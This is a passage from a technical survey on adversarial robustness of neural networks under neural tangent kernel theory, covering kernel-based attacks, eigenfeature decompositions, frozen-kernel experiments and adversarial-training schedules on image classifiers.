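
### Is this why practical networks are fragile?

The theorems show that networks can be vulnerable without learned features or any training. It remains unclear whether practical networks are fragile for the same reason, because their weights generally move much further than the theorem permits, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, as random ones do. Fragility can also have other causes, such as the bias of gradient flow towards non-robust solutions, which Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022.

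The slope left over from initialization also cannot explain why adversarial examples often transfer between practical networks trained from different random starts. In the theorems, the attack direction comes from the random initial weights, and two networks with independent initial weights have almost perpendicular random gradients. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 at $d = 3072$. A step that flips the first network's output would therefore shift the second's by about 2% of its typical size, roughly what a random step of the same length would do.

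## Computing adversarial perturbations from a kernel fixed before training

A lazily trained network computes kernel regression on the training labels plus a remainder from its random initial weights. The theorem of Wang and colleagues relies on the remainder and does not establish whether the kernel-regression part is also fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe attacked that part directly. Their attack uses the kernel, training inputs and training labels, so an attacker can compute it before training.

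### From the kernel to a perturbation

Kernel regression gives the prediction $f_t(x)$ after training time $t$ as an explicit formula in $x$, which one can differentiate. The attack is FGSM applied to that formula:

$$\tilde x = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big),$$

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\;\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\big)\,\mathbf y .$$

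The second line is easiest to read from the right. It starts with the training labels $\mathbf y$. The bracket accounts for how long training has run. It is zero at $t=0$ and approaches the identity matrix once training has fitted all the labels. Multiplying by $\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ then gives $n$ coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$, one for each training input, such that

$$f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

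The attacker computes these coefficients once and can reuse them for every input. Only $\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)$ depends on the input under attack. Its $i$-th column points in the direction that increases $\Theta(x,x_i)$ fastest as $x$ moves. The gradient of the prediction is the sum of these columns, weighted by the $c_i$.

For the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, the infinite-width kernel is

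$$\Theta(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\left(\frac12 - \frac{\angle(x,x')}{2\pi}\right),$$

where $\angle(x,x')$ is the angle between the two inputs. The second factor is the probability that a random neuron is active on both of them. It replaces the share of such neurons in a finite network.

The factor $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)$ comes from the loss. Tsilivis and Kempe pass the prediction through a sigmoid $\sigma$ and use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to $x$ is $(\sigma(f_t(x)) - \hat y)\,\nabla_x f_t(x)$, with $\hat y = 1$ for the positive class and $0$ for the negative. The sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the first factor has the sign of $-y$. They call the resulting perturbation the optimal one-step attack, and it is optimal to first order in the perturbation. An attacker who doesn't know the true label $y$ can use the sign of $f_t(x)$ instead, since an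 attack only matters where the prediction is correct.

The attacker needs the architecture and the labelled training set, but not the weights or any queries to the network. Tsilivis and Kempe describe the attack as "training free". It requires no network training, but computing the coefficients amounts to fitting a kernel regression to the whole training set. For 10,000 images, the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ has 100 million entries.

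### The test on lazy networks

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons. The tasks were to classify MNIST's handwritten digits into ten classes and to tell cars from planes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained three networks per dataset from different random starts, using the squared loss, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 passes of gradient descent over the full training set. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10.

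At many points during training, they measured the cosine similarity between the network's loss gradient with respect to the input and the gradient from the kernel formula. They report very strong alignment throughout training on both tasks. Perturbations from the kernel also lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as FGSM perturbations from the networks' own gradients, and by the end of training both reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

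The agreement in direction is stronger evidence than the matching scores of zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so two attacks of different strength can both reach it if the budget is large. The MNIST budget is large. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, a step of 0.25 per pixel was already enough to give a linear model 99% error. The agreement in direction was also not guaranteed. Theory predicts that the outputs of a lazy network and its kernel stay close, but two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes.

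Three choices in the set-up favour the kernel. The formula assumes a network whose output starts at zero, so Tsilivis and Kempe subtract the initial output $f_0$ whenever they measure a network. They also draw the initial hidden weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes the leftover random slope a hundred times smaller than it is with standard normal weights. Finally, they match the time scales of network and kernel by hand at one point, after 1,000 passes, and assume proportionality from there. These choices are legitimate because the kernel formula is meant to describe the trained part of the network. The test shows that this part is fragile by itself, which the theorems about random slopes could not show.

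The kernel-regression part does not depend on the random initialization, so its fragile directions don't either. Tsilivis and Kempe found that gradients from networks with different random initializations differed very little and clustered around the kernel's gradient. Fixed features can therefore produce perturbations that work on several networks, at least when the networks share an architecture and a training set.

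This shows that a kernel fixed before training can identify perturbations that work, but in a narrow setting. Tsilivis and Kempe chose networks that would stay close to the kernel regime, and say that the attack's strength on other architectures and datasets needs thorough study. Attacks computed from the initial kernel fail on a ResNet-18, a deep image network of the kind people use in practice.

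### Other attacks built on the same formula

Yuan and Wu had used the same kernel prediction in 2021 for a different purpose, the neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA). The attacker perturbs the training images $X$ rather than the test inputs, so that a network trained on the perturbed images does badly on clean ones. An image owner might do this to make published photographs useless as training data. Finding such perturbations normally requires retraining a network for every candidate. With the kernel formula, the trained network's prediction is an explicit function of $X$, so the attacker can use its gradient to find the perturbations.

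In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) say that both NTGA and Tsilivis and Kempe's attack transfer strongly between models, though Tsilivis and Kempe tested theirs only on lazy two-layer networks. But in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's own experiments, adversarial training and simple image transformations weakened NTGA, and several newer methods that don't use the kernel protected data better.

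*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel-regime theory to justify estimating a network's input gradient from its hidden state by linear regression. This method requires the trained network, so one cannot prepare the attack before training.

### Splitting a prediction by eigenvectors

The kernel formula also gives a precise meaning to the "features" of a network in the kernel regime. Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the eigenvectors of $\Theta(X,X)$, each of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$. The prediction at the end of training is then a sum of $n$ functions:

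$$f_\infty(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,(v_i\cdot\mathbf y).$$

Each eigenfeature $f^{(i)}$ is a function of the input that can serve as a classifier by itself. It is therefore a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and it comes from a feature map that never changes. The gradient of $f_\infty$ is the sum of the eigenfeatures' gradients, so one can trace how much each one contributes to the attack.

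For a linear kernel, $\Theta(x,x') = x\cdot x'$, one can work out how an eigenfeature's robustness depends on its eigenvalue. This is the tangent kernel of the linear model $w\cdot x$. Take two training points, $(1, 0.1)$ with label $+1$ and $(1,-0.1)$ with label $-1$. The kernel matrix is

$$\Theta(X,X) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue 2 and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue 0.02. The labels $(1,-1)$ lie entirely along the second, so $\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\mathbf y = \mathbf y/0.02 = (50,-50)$. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two coordinates of $x$, the prediction is

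$$f(x) = 50\,(x_1 + 0.1x_2) - 50\,(x_1 - 0.1x_2) = 10\,x_2 .$$

At $(1,0.1)$ the output is 1. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.1 brings it to zero, and any larger change flips the prediction.

Now change the second point to $(-1, 0.1)$ and keep the labels. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix become $-0.99$, and the labels now lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The coefficients are $\mathbf y/2 = (0.5,-0.5)$, and

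$$f(x) = 0.5\,(x_1 + 0.1x_2) - 0.5\,(-x_1 + 0.1x_2) = x_1 .$$

An attacker now has to change the first coordinate by more than 1 to flip the prediction.

| Training points | Eigenvalue carrying the labels | Prediction | Change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ | 0.02 | $10\,x_2$ | 0.1 |
| $(1,0.1)$ and $(-1,0.1)$ | 2 | $x_1$ | 1 |

Both models fit their labels exactly with the same two-coordinate feature map. The first model is ten times easier to fool because its classes differ only in a direction in which the data hardly vary. It also takes a hundred times as long to train, because the error along an eigenvector decays as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$.

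The same pattern holds for every linear kernel. Each eigenvector $v_i$ with a nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction $u_i$ of length one in the input space, and

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{v_i\cdot\mathbf y}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The eigenfeature changes sign where $u_i\cdot x = 0$, so the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the eigenfeature's decision boundary is $|u_i\cdot x|$. The squared distances of the $n$ training points sum to $\lambda_i$, so their root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{\lambda_i/n}$. For the two examples, this gives $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{2/2} = 1$. Eigenfeatures with large eigenvalues are robust because the data spread widely along them.

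*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for general tangent kernels under a smoothness assumption, a perturbation of fixed size changes $f^{(i)}$ by at most order $1/\lambda_i$. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that eigenfeatures with small eigenvalues are fragile. The bound is loose for linear kernels, where the slope grows like $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ for a given label component $v_i\cdot\mathbf y$. In the paper's analysis, directions with large eigenvalues are robust only if they align with the signal. The first two-point example illustrates this condition. Its direction with eigenvalue 2 is unrelated to the labels, so the stability of that direction does not help the classifier.

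### Robust features first, fragile ones later

When the labels lie along several eigenvectors, the order in which training fits them affects robustness. The earlier two-pixel problem, in which the first pixel equals the label in 90% of cases and the second always equals $0.1y$, shows how. On a large sample, a linear kernel has two eigenfeatures, approximately

$$0.80\,x_1 + 0.06\,x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.80\,x_1 + 9.94\,x_2 .$$

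The first feature has an eigenvalue about 280 times that of the second. Alone, it is 90% accurate with or without an attack of size 0.2 per pixel. The second feature is 100% accurate on clean inputs and 0% accurate under attack, so it is a useful non-robust feature. Their sum is $10\,x_2$, the fragile classifier that training produces.

Suppose training fits 99% of the first eigenfeature in one minute. Robust accuracy then stays at 90% until about minute 30, when it falls to zero because training has fit enough of the second eigenfeature to make every input vulnerable. Clean accuracy stays at 90% until about minute 36, when it rises to 100%, so for about six minutes the classifier has lost its robustness without becoming more accurate. Stopping before robust accuracy falls would prevent this. Singh and colleagues likewise argue that early stopping can replace removing fragile directions in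 a model that is linear in its features.

Tsilivis and Kempe looked for the same ordering in image data. They computed eigenfeatures for the kernels of fully connected networks of five depths and convolutional networks of two depths, and studied the 100 with the largest eigenvalues. They measured an eigenfeature's usefulness by its accuracy as a classifier on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy on the same images after an FGSM attack on that eigenfeature alone, with the same budgets as before.

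For both datasets and all these kernels, the robust eigenfeatures tended to be those with the largest eigenvalues. Many others were useful but had little or no accuracy left under attack. The gradients of the first few eigenfeatures looked similar across architectures and were partly interpretable. On one car image, the fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The gradients of the useful but non-robust eigenfeatures looked like noise. Training fits the eigenfeatures with large eigenvalues first, which Tsilivis and Kempe take to explain why a network's loss gradient starts out coherent and becomes noisy, and why robustness tends to fall as accuracy rises.

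The result supports Ilyas and colleagues' claim that ordinary classifiers rely on both robust and non-robust features, and it involves no feature learning in the kernel sense. But "robust" is a weak label here, because Tsilivis and Kempe apply it to any eigenfeature whose accuracy under attack is clearly above zero. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image would meet that standard, with 50% accuracy on cars and planes. The ordering is also only a tendency, because an attacker changes $x$, while the eigenvalues of a non-linear kernel relate to distances between points $\phi(x)$ in the space of the feature map. The relation is the same as for a linear kernel, but a small change in $x$ can move $\phi(x)$ a long way.

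A feature with a large eigenvalue may also be the wrong one to use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but are irrelevant to the task, and associates them with the largest eigenvalues. A classifier could therefore resist small perturbations and still rely on shortcuts.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, applies the eigenvector analysis to kernels that have changed during training. In small networks trained on modular addition, the leading eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel came to match the functions that the network is known to use to solve the task. This match developed during training. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard analysis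 of the model's activations did. Lin does not test robustness, so it remains unknown whether the leading eigenfeatures of such learned kernels are also the robust ones.

### Keeping only the robust eigenfeatures

If a classifier is a sum of robust and fragile functions, an obvious defence is to delete the fragile ones. This works in the two-pixel problem, where the first eigenfeature alone keeps 90% accuracy under attack. To test the defence on images, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the eigenfeatures by measured robustness, kept the $r$ most robust with their original eigenvalues, and attacked the resulting classifier with FGSM and ten steps of PGD.

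On cars and planes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate number $r$ of eigenfeatures. On the ten MNIST digits, they found no $r$ that gave a reasonably accurate classifier without sacrificing robustness. They conclude that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough for robust classification, at least for the kernels they studied, and that something like adversarial training seems necessary.

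The first half of that conclusion is well supported for MNIST, but it does not follow that a robust classifier needs a new feature map. The ranking tests each eigenfeature against an attack on that eigenfeature alone, whereas a single perturbation can shift many at once, and a sum in which large terms partly cancel can have a small margin even if each term is stable. Deletion also leaves the remaining coefficients at the values set by ordinary training. Adversarial training on the same fixed feature map could produce entirely different coefficients, including ones that combine robust and fragile eigenfeatures so that their weaknesses offset each other, and the experiment does not cover these classifiers.

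Deleting directions from learned features has not improved robustness much more. Singh and colleagues take the last hidden layer of a trained network and score each eigenvector of its feature covariance by the eigenvalue times the squared weight that the classifier places on it. They then project the features onto the highest-scoring eigenvectors. On a ResNet-18 already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 43.3%. Applying the same projection one layer earlier lowered it to 36.1%.

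## How the kernel of a practical network changes, and what that does to attacks

Tsilivis and Kempe's attack worked on networks they had set up to keep the kernel nearly constant. In ordinary training, the kernel changes a lot, mostly early on. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked this change in a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of the ResNet-18, by measuring the kernel distance between successive points in training. The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs (passes over the training set), then kept changing at a slower, steady rate until the end of training, even in a run with a constant learning rate.

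To measure how much this change helped, they first trained the network normally for $t$ epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation around the weights it had reached and trained only that approximation. With $t=0$, this is equivalent to training with the initial kernel. With $t$ at 3 or 4, the error was at least three times lower than with $t=0$. With $t$ between 30 and 90, in a schedule of 200 epochs, the linear model was about as accurate as a network trained normally throughout.

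A small learning rate is not enough to put a network of ordinary width into the kernel regime, which also requires large width. Fort and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the full network at a very low learning rate after epoch $t$. When they switched to the low rate within the first few epochs, the full network still beat the linear model.

A kernel that changes early in training and then stays nearly fixed is still learned, unlike the kernel of lazy training. Once the kernel has stopped changing much, some of the mathematics of lazy training applies, including the splitting of predictions by eigenvectors. But computing the kernel's feature map requires training the network for a while first, and theorems about weights that stay close to their random starting point don't cover this case.

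### Standard, linearized and centred training

Loo, Hasani and colleagues added attacks to this two-phase design in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) for $t$ epochs ($0 \le t \le 100$), using either clean images or adversarial training. The second phase lasted another 100 epochs and, in most experiments, used only clean images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

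Write $\theta_t$ for the weights at the end of the first phase. Loo and colleagues compare three models:

$$\text{standard:}\quad f(x;\theta)$$

$$\text{linearized:}\quad f(x;\theta_t) + (\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)$$

$$\text{centred:}\quad (\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)$$

Standard training can change the feature map, while linearized training keeps it fixed and only adds a correction to the output $f(x;\theta_t)$ of the network from the first phase. If that network already fits the training data, there is little to correct, and the linearized model keeps its predictions and their weaknesses.

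Centred training drops the old output, so at the start of the second phase the model returns zero for every image and has to fit all the labels again using the frozen feature map. The first phase can therefore influence the result only through the kernel. With the squared loss and enough training, the result would be kernel regression with the kernel from epoch $t$ in place of the initial one.

A ResNet's batch normalization layers rescale signals using running averages of their mean and spread. If these averages keep updating, the gradients change, and so does the feature map. Loo and colleagues therefore froze the averages after the first phase. When they let the averages update in one experiment, the clean accuracy of a centred classifier fell from 81.7% to 30.8%, although the kernel had moved by a distance of only 0.0012.

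### Attacks from the initial kernel do not transfer

For each of these classifiers, Loo and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD and tried them on the network that standard training produces after 100 epochs. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be that network's accuracy on clean test images, $A_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy on examples made against itself, and $A$ its accuracy on the examples under test. Their measure of transfer is

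$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{own}}} .$$

A value of 1 means the examples lower the network's accuracy as much as its own adversarial examples do, and 0 means they don't lower it at all. If a network is 90% accurate on clean images, 0% on its own adversarial examples and 45% on those made for another model, then $\tau = 0.5$.

Adversarial examples made with the initial kernel did not transfer at all, whether the target network had trained on clean images or adversarially, but examples made with early learned kernels did. In normal training, transfer rose steeply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined. Loo and colleagues conclude from this that the finished network's weaknesses resemble those of some earlier kernels more than those of its final kernel. Transfer rose more slowly in adversarial training. Attacks on centred classifiers were much less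 effective overall than attacks on standard or linearized ones. The success of the linearized attacks is less informative, because a linearized model contains the output of the network from the first phase.

The initial kernel's failure contrasts sharply with Tsilivis and Kempe's result for lazy networks, but the two experiments differ in almost every way.

| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Loo and colleagues |
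|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two layers, fully connected | ResNet-18, convolutional, with batch normalization |
| Width | 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons | Ordinary |
| Training | Gradient descent with a small learning rate, close to the kernel regime | Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a large change of kernel |
| Classes | 2 for photographs, 10 for digits | 10 or 100, all photographs |
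| Kernel used for the attack | Infinite-width limit | Initial kernel of the finite network |
| Effect on the trained network | About the same as its own attack | None |

Theory suggests that the change in the kernel is the explanation, because the kernel formula describes a trained network only if the kernel does not change during training. But the initial kernel also produced a very poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 34.11% after centred training on CIFAR-10. A classifier this inaccurate is unlikely to find the pixel changes that mislead an accurate network, whatever the reason for its inaccuracy.

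Accuracy cannot fully explain the changes in transfer, since transfer declined after epoch 15 even though the kernel from epoch 100 supported a classifier with 85.06% clean accuracy. Accuracy may still be enough to explain the failure at epoch 0.

A more accurate kernel would allow a fairer test. The 82% to 84% that Chizat and colleagues quote for other fixed representations is far above 34%. An infinite-width convolutional kernel would also avoid the random variation in a single finite network's initial kernel. If attacks from an accurate kernel of this kind fooled a trained ResNet, the initial kernel's failure would be little evidence about feature learning. If they failed while attacks from other models of equal accuracy succeeded, that would be good evidence that the perturbations that fool practical networks depend on learned features. The comparison with other models is necessary because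 adversarial examples often transfer between accurate classifiers of different kinds.

None of these papers includes that test. Tsilivis and Kempe did not try their convolutional kernels against trained convolutional networks, and they note that the derivatives of a kernel take a lot of computation.

Loo and colleagues suggest that theoretical work on the initial kernel, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, may not accurately describe the adversarial examples of practical networks. This is a reasonable conclusion about which perturbations fool a practical network, but it does not count against the theorems, which do not imply that a random network's adversarial examples will fool a trained one. The classifier built on the initial kernel was itself fragile, with a robust accuracy of 0%.

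### Robustness from a learned kernel

Loo and colleagues then measured how robust a centred classifier can be on each kernel, including with adversarial training in the second phase. The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Frozen kernel | Second phase | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Clean images | 34.11 | 0.00 |
| Initial | Adversarial training | 10.46 | 6.27 |
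| After 100 epochs of normal training | Clean images | 85.06 | 41.41 |
| After 100 epochs of normal training | Adversarial training | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | Clean images | 79.65 | 55.46 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | Adversarial training | 81.23 | 57.50 |
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | – | 81.58 | 51.77 |

The 41.41% figure is the strangest in the table because neither phase of training used adversarial examples, and the network that supplied the kernel had no robust accuracy. The runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9.75 points. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figure was 14.16%, with a standard deviation of about one point.

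Loo and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which the kernels contribute. For the squared loss, adding up the step equation of the tangent kernel from the start of training gives

$$f_T(x) \approx f_0(x) + \eta\sum_{t<T}\sum_{i=1}^n \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f_t(x_i)\big).$$

Each kernel $\Theta_t$ contributes to the network's output in proportion to the errors that remain at time $t$. The errors are large at the beginning, so the early kernels, which give little or no robustness, determine most of the output. By about epoch 30 the network had essentially fitted its training data, so the later, more robust kernels had almost no effect on the output. Centred training fits all the labels again using only the last kernel.

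This ordering can hold in the same network as the seemingly opposite one that Tsilivis and Kempe found for fixed kernels, where training fits the robust eigenfeatures first and the fragile ones later. Their ordering concerns the eigenfeatures of one kernel, while that of Loo and colleagues concerns a sequence of different kernels.

Robustness also depended on keeping the kernel frozen. A centred classifier using the kernel from epoch 10 of adversarial training reached 62.09% robust accuracy, higher than with the kernel from epoch 100. Loo and colleagues then repeated the second phase with ordinary gradient descent on all weights, still subtracting the old output. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the kernel moved a distance of 0.014 and robust accuracy was 44.99%, below the 48.73% of the network from the first phase.

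The 76.15% figure is the most relevant to how networks become robust. The feature map came from normal training, and adversarial training in the second phase changed only the weights on it. Reweighting made the classifier robust in the two-pixel problem in the same way, but here the features are learned. The same procedure on the initial feature map left clean accuracy at about chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that robustness requires learned features, but ordinary training on clean images can supply them.

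However, the initial kernel's failure does not rule out a robust classifier on its feature map, since 100 epochs of training may not have been enough to find one. The linearized networks of Chizat and colleagues did not even fit their training data, and adversarial training is a harder optimisation problem.

Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the jump to 76.15%, but they offer two guesses. The first phase may capture the global structure of the task, leaving only local structure to the second, or it may help that adversarial training is more stable when only linear weights change.

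### Has PGD found the worst perturbations?

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds obtained with PGD. Loo and colleagues warn that PGD, which was designed to attack standard networks, is unproven against linearized or centred ones. No one appears to have published an evaluation of these frozen-kernel classifiers with stronger attacks.

There are some reasons to suspect that the 76.15% robust accuracy is overstated. The classifier loses only 8.7 points under attack, whereas one trained with ordinary adversarial training loses 29.8. Much of the robustness also disappears when the kernel changes very slightly, so it may depend more on the model's linear form than on its features. Attacks on centred classifiers also transfer poorly, which could be because PGD finds poor adversarial examples for them or because their features really are different. However, PGD reduced the accuracy of the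 centred classifier on the initial kernel to 0%, so it does not fail against centred models in general.

Stronger attacks lower measured robustness even for standard networks. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a ResNet-18 with 55.17% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 50.50% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. *Ignition Phase* reports a much larger drop for an adversarially trained network on handwritten digits, from 96.85% under PGD to 48.74% under AutoAttack, though the comparison holds only if the two attacks had equal budgets. A check that takes little compute would be to attack the frozen-kernel classifiers with examples made against other models. If those examples did more damage than PGD applied to the classifiers themselves, the reported robustness would be overstated.

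The comparison with ordinary adversarial training is also too favourable to the frozen kernel. Li and colleagues' 55.17% is for changes of 8/255 per pixel, yet it exceeds the 51.77% that Loo and colleagues' baseline reached at 4/255. At 8/255, that baseline reached only 35.80%. Loo and colleagues say they did not tune their settings optimally. Their main findings still held at 8/255, where a centred classifier reached 49.15% with the adversarially trained kernel and 32.29% with the normally trained one.

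These doubts make the robustness of the classifiers on learned kernels provisional. They do not affect the result for the ordinary classifier on the initial kernel, which is certainly fragile because the upper bound on its robust accuracy is 0%.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

In the last part of their paper, Tsilivis and Kempe also studied training outside the kernel regime. They trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with PGD examples at 8/255, and computed the kernel on the current batch of training images. In both cases the kernel rotated rapidly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training it rotated faster and further but settled much earlier, and it stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under normal training it kept growing, and its final norm was orders of magnitude larger. They find the difference in norm plausible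 because each entry of the kernel measures the similarity of two images, and a robust model should treat images as similar less readily.

Tsilivis and Kempe also measured how much of the kernel lies in its leading directions, by dividing the sum of the 20 largest squared eigenvalues by the sum of all of them. Adversarial training raised this share well above its level in normal training. Since the robust eigenfeatures of fixed kernels tended to have large eigenvalues, they infer that adversarial training makes the network rely more on robust features. But they found this tendency in fixed kernels with normal training data, and did not test whether it holds for the eigenfeatures of an adversarially trained kernel. The 2026 work linking the largest eigenvalues to shortcut features is another reason for caution.

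Loo and colleagues computed kernels on 500 training images and found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both normal and adversarial training, though the two kernels differed. When they switched from normal to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start. This suggests that the normally trained kernel is closer to the adversarially trained one than to the initial one.

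Their results seem to conflict with Tsilivis and Kempe's on one point, because they found the adversarially trained kernel to be less concentrated. They used the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates completely and equals the number of eigenvalues if all are the same. The two measures can rise together, however. Suppose that a kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and 499 eigenvalues of 1. Its top 20 hold 95% of the sum of squares, and its effective rank is about 278. A kernel with 40 equal eigenvalues and 460 zeros has lower values of both, at 50% and 40. Adversarial training may therefore strengthen a few leading directions and also spread the remainder more evenly.

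To see what the top eigenvectors represent, Loo and colleagues generated images that match them as closely as possible. For the initial kernel, these images looked like pure noise. For the normally trained kernel they showed something like the edges of objects, and for the adversarially trained kernel they clearly belonged to different classes. Loo and colleagues take this as support for feature purification, the theory that adversarial training cleans up the features a network has learned.

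Li and colleagues followed the kernel for 200 epochs, twice as long, and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then stayed almost constant until epoch 100. When the learning rate dropped, the kernel began to change sharply again and kept doing so until training ended. The settling reported in the 2022 papers may therefore be only a plateau.

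The longer runs also cast doubt on two of Loo and colleagues' findings. Robust networks had a higher effective rank only before epoch 100, and afterwards the rank was no longer related to robustness. Li and colleagues also report that different training methods led to the same kernel during the plateau, and that large differences appeared only after the learning rate dropped.

The disagreement about the plateau may be mostly one of degree. Loo and colleagues also found that the normally and adversarially trained kernels were relatively close. But a small distance between kernels can accompany a large change in behaviour. In one case, the kernel moved by only 0.014 while robust accuracy fell by 17 points. A large distance can also have little effect on accuracy, since Li and colleagues found that networks with initial weights from different distributions ended with different kernels but similar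 accuracy.

Long adversarial training also causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls as training continues. Loo and colleagues saw this in their runs at 8/255. A changing kernel may not be needed to explain it, since *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) derives an explanation by extending tangent-kernel theory to the adversarial training of wide networks.

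### Normal training as a first phase

If all training methods lead to much the same kernel at first, there is little reason to use adversarial examples in the early epochs. Li and colleagues therefore trained on clean images for the first 100 of 200 epochs. An epoch took them 90 seconds with adversarial examples and 25 seconds with clean images, so the total training time fell from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.50% to 49.02%. With 140 clean epochs, training took 8,900 seconds and robust accuracy was 47.20%.

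The 2025 paper *Ignition Phase* applies the same schedule to several methods of adversarial training, using clean data for the first 20 of 100 epochs. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%, and training took about 17% less time. Most of the robustness appeared within about five epochs of the switch to adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* attributes this speed to features learned in the clean phase, which adversarial training can refine rather than build from scratch, but it does not measure the kernel.

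The two papers differ on how long the clean phase can last. In *Ignition Phase*, the best share was 10% to 30% of all epochs, and with half of the epochs clean, robust accuracy fell from 40.13% to 36.8%. In Li and colleagues' runs, it barely fell when half of the epochs were clean. The learning rate is a likely reason. Li and colleagues kept it at its full value for 100 epochs, whereas *Ignition Phase* lowered it gradually from the start, so a late switch left only small steps for the adversarial phase. This explanation fits another of Li and colleagues' results. Moving the switch from epoch 140 to epoch 150, when the learning rate drops for the second time, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by another 3.6 points.

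These schedules start with normal training and then switch to adversarial training. Loo and colleagues obtained robustness with the opposite order, in which adversarial training shaped the kernel first and clean training followed. The schedules are closer to the experiment that gave 76.15%, which also started from normal training, but they leave all weights free to change after the switch. The adversarial phase may therefore succeed mainly by putting new weights on features that normal training has already learned, or by quickly changing the features themselves. The kernel starts moving again after epoch 100, which favours the second explanation, though this happens in normal training too. Freezing the kernel at the switch, continuing with adversarial training and testing the result with AutoAttack would help to separate the two explanations.

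## How networks with changing features are analysed

In the kernel regime, one can write down the trained predictor before training starts. This stops working once features move. The step equation of the tangent kernel still holds at every moment, but the kernel now has an equation of its own:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Theta_t(x,x') = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n \Gamma_t(x,x',x_i)\,\big(y_i - f_t(x_i)\big).$$

By the chain rule, $\Gamma_t(x,x',x_i) = \nabla_\theta\Theta_t(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)$. This function of three inputs also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a function of four inputs, and so on without end. In the kernel regime, $\Gamma_t$ vanishes as the width grows, so the step equation is enough to describe training.

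The errors $y_i - f_t(x_i)$ appear in the kernel's equation, so the kernel depends on the labels and on the whole path of training. Kunin and colleagues could solve their one-neuron model exactly because one combination of its weights stays constant during training, but larger networks generally have too few such constants. Finding such a network's kernel means following its training, so an attacker cannot prepare Tsilivis and Kempe's attack in advance.

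Theorists have made the analysis tractable either by taking the network's width to infinity in a way that still lets features change, or by simplifying the data or the model.

### Output scale and learning rate

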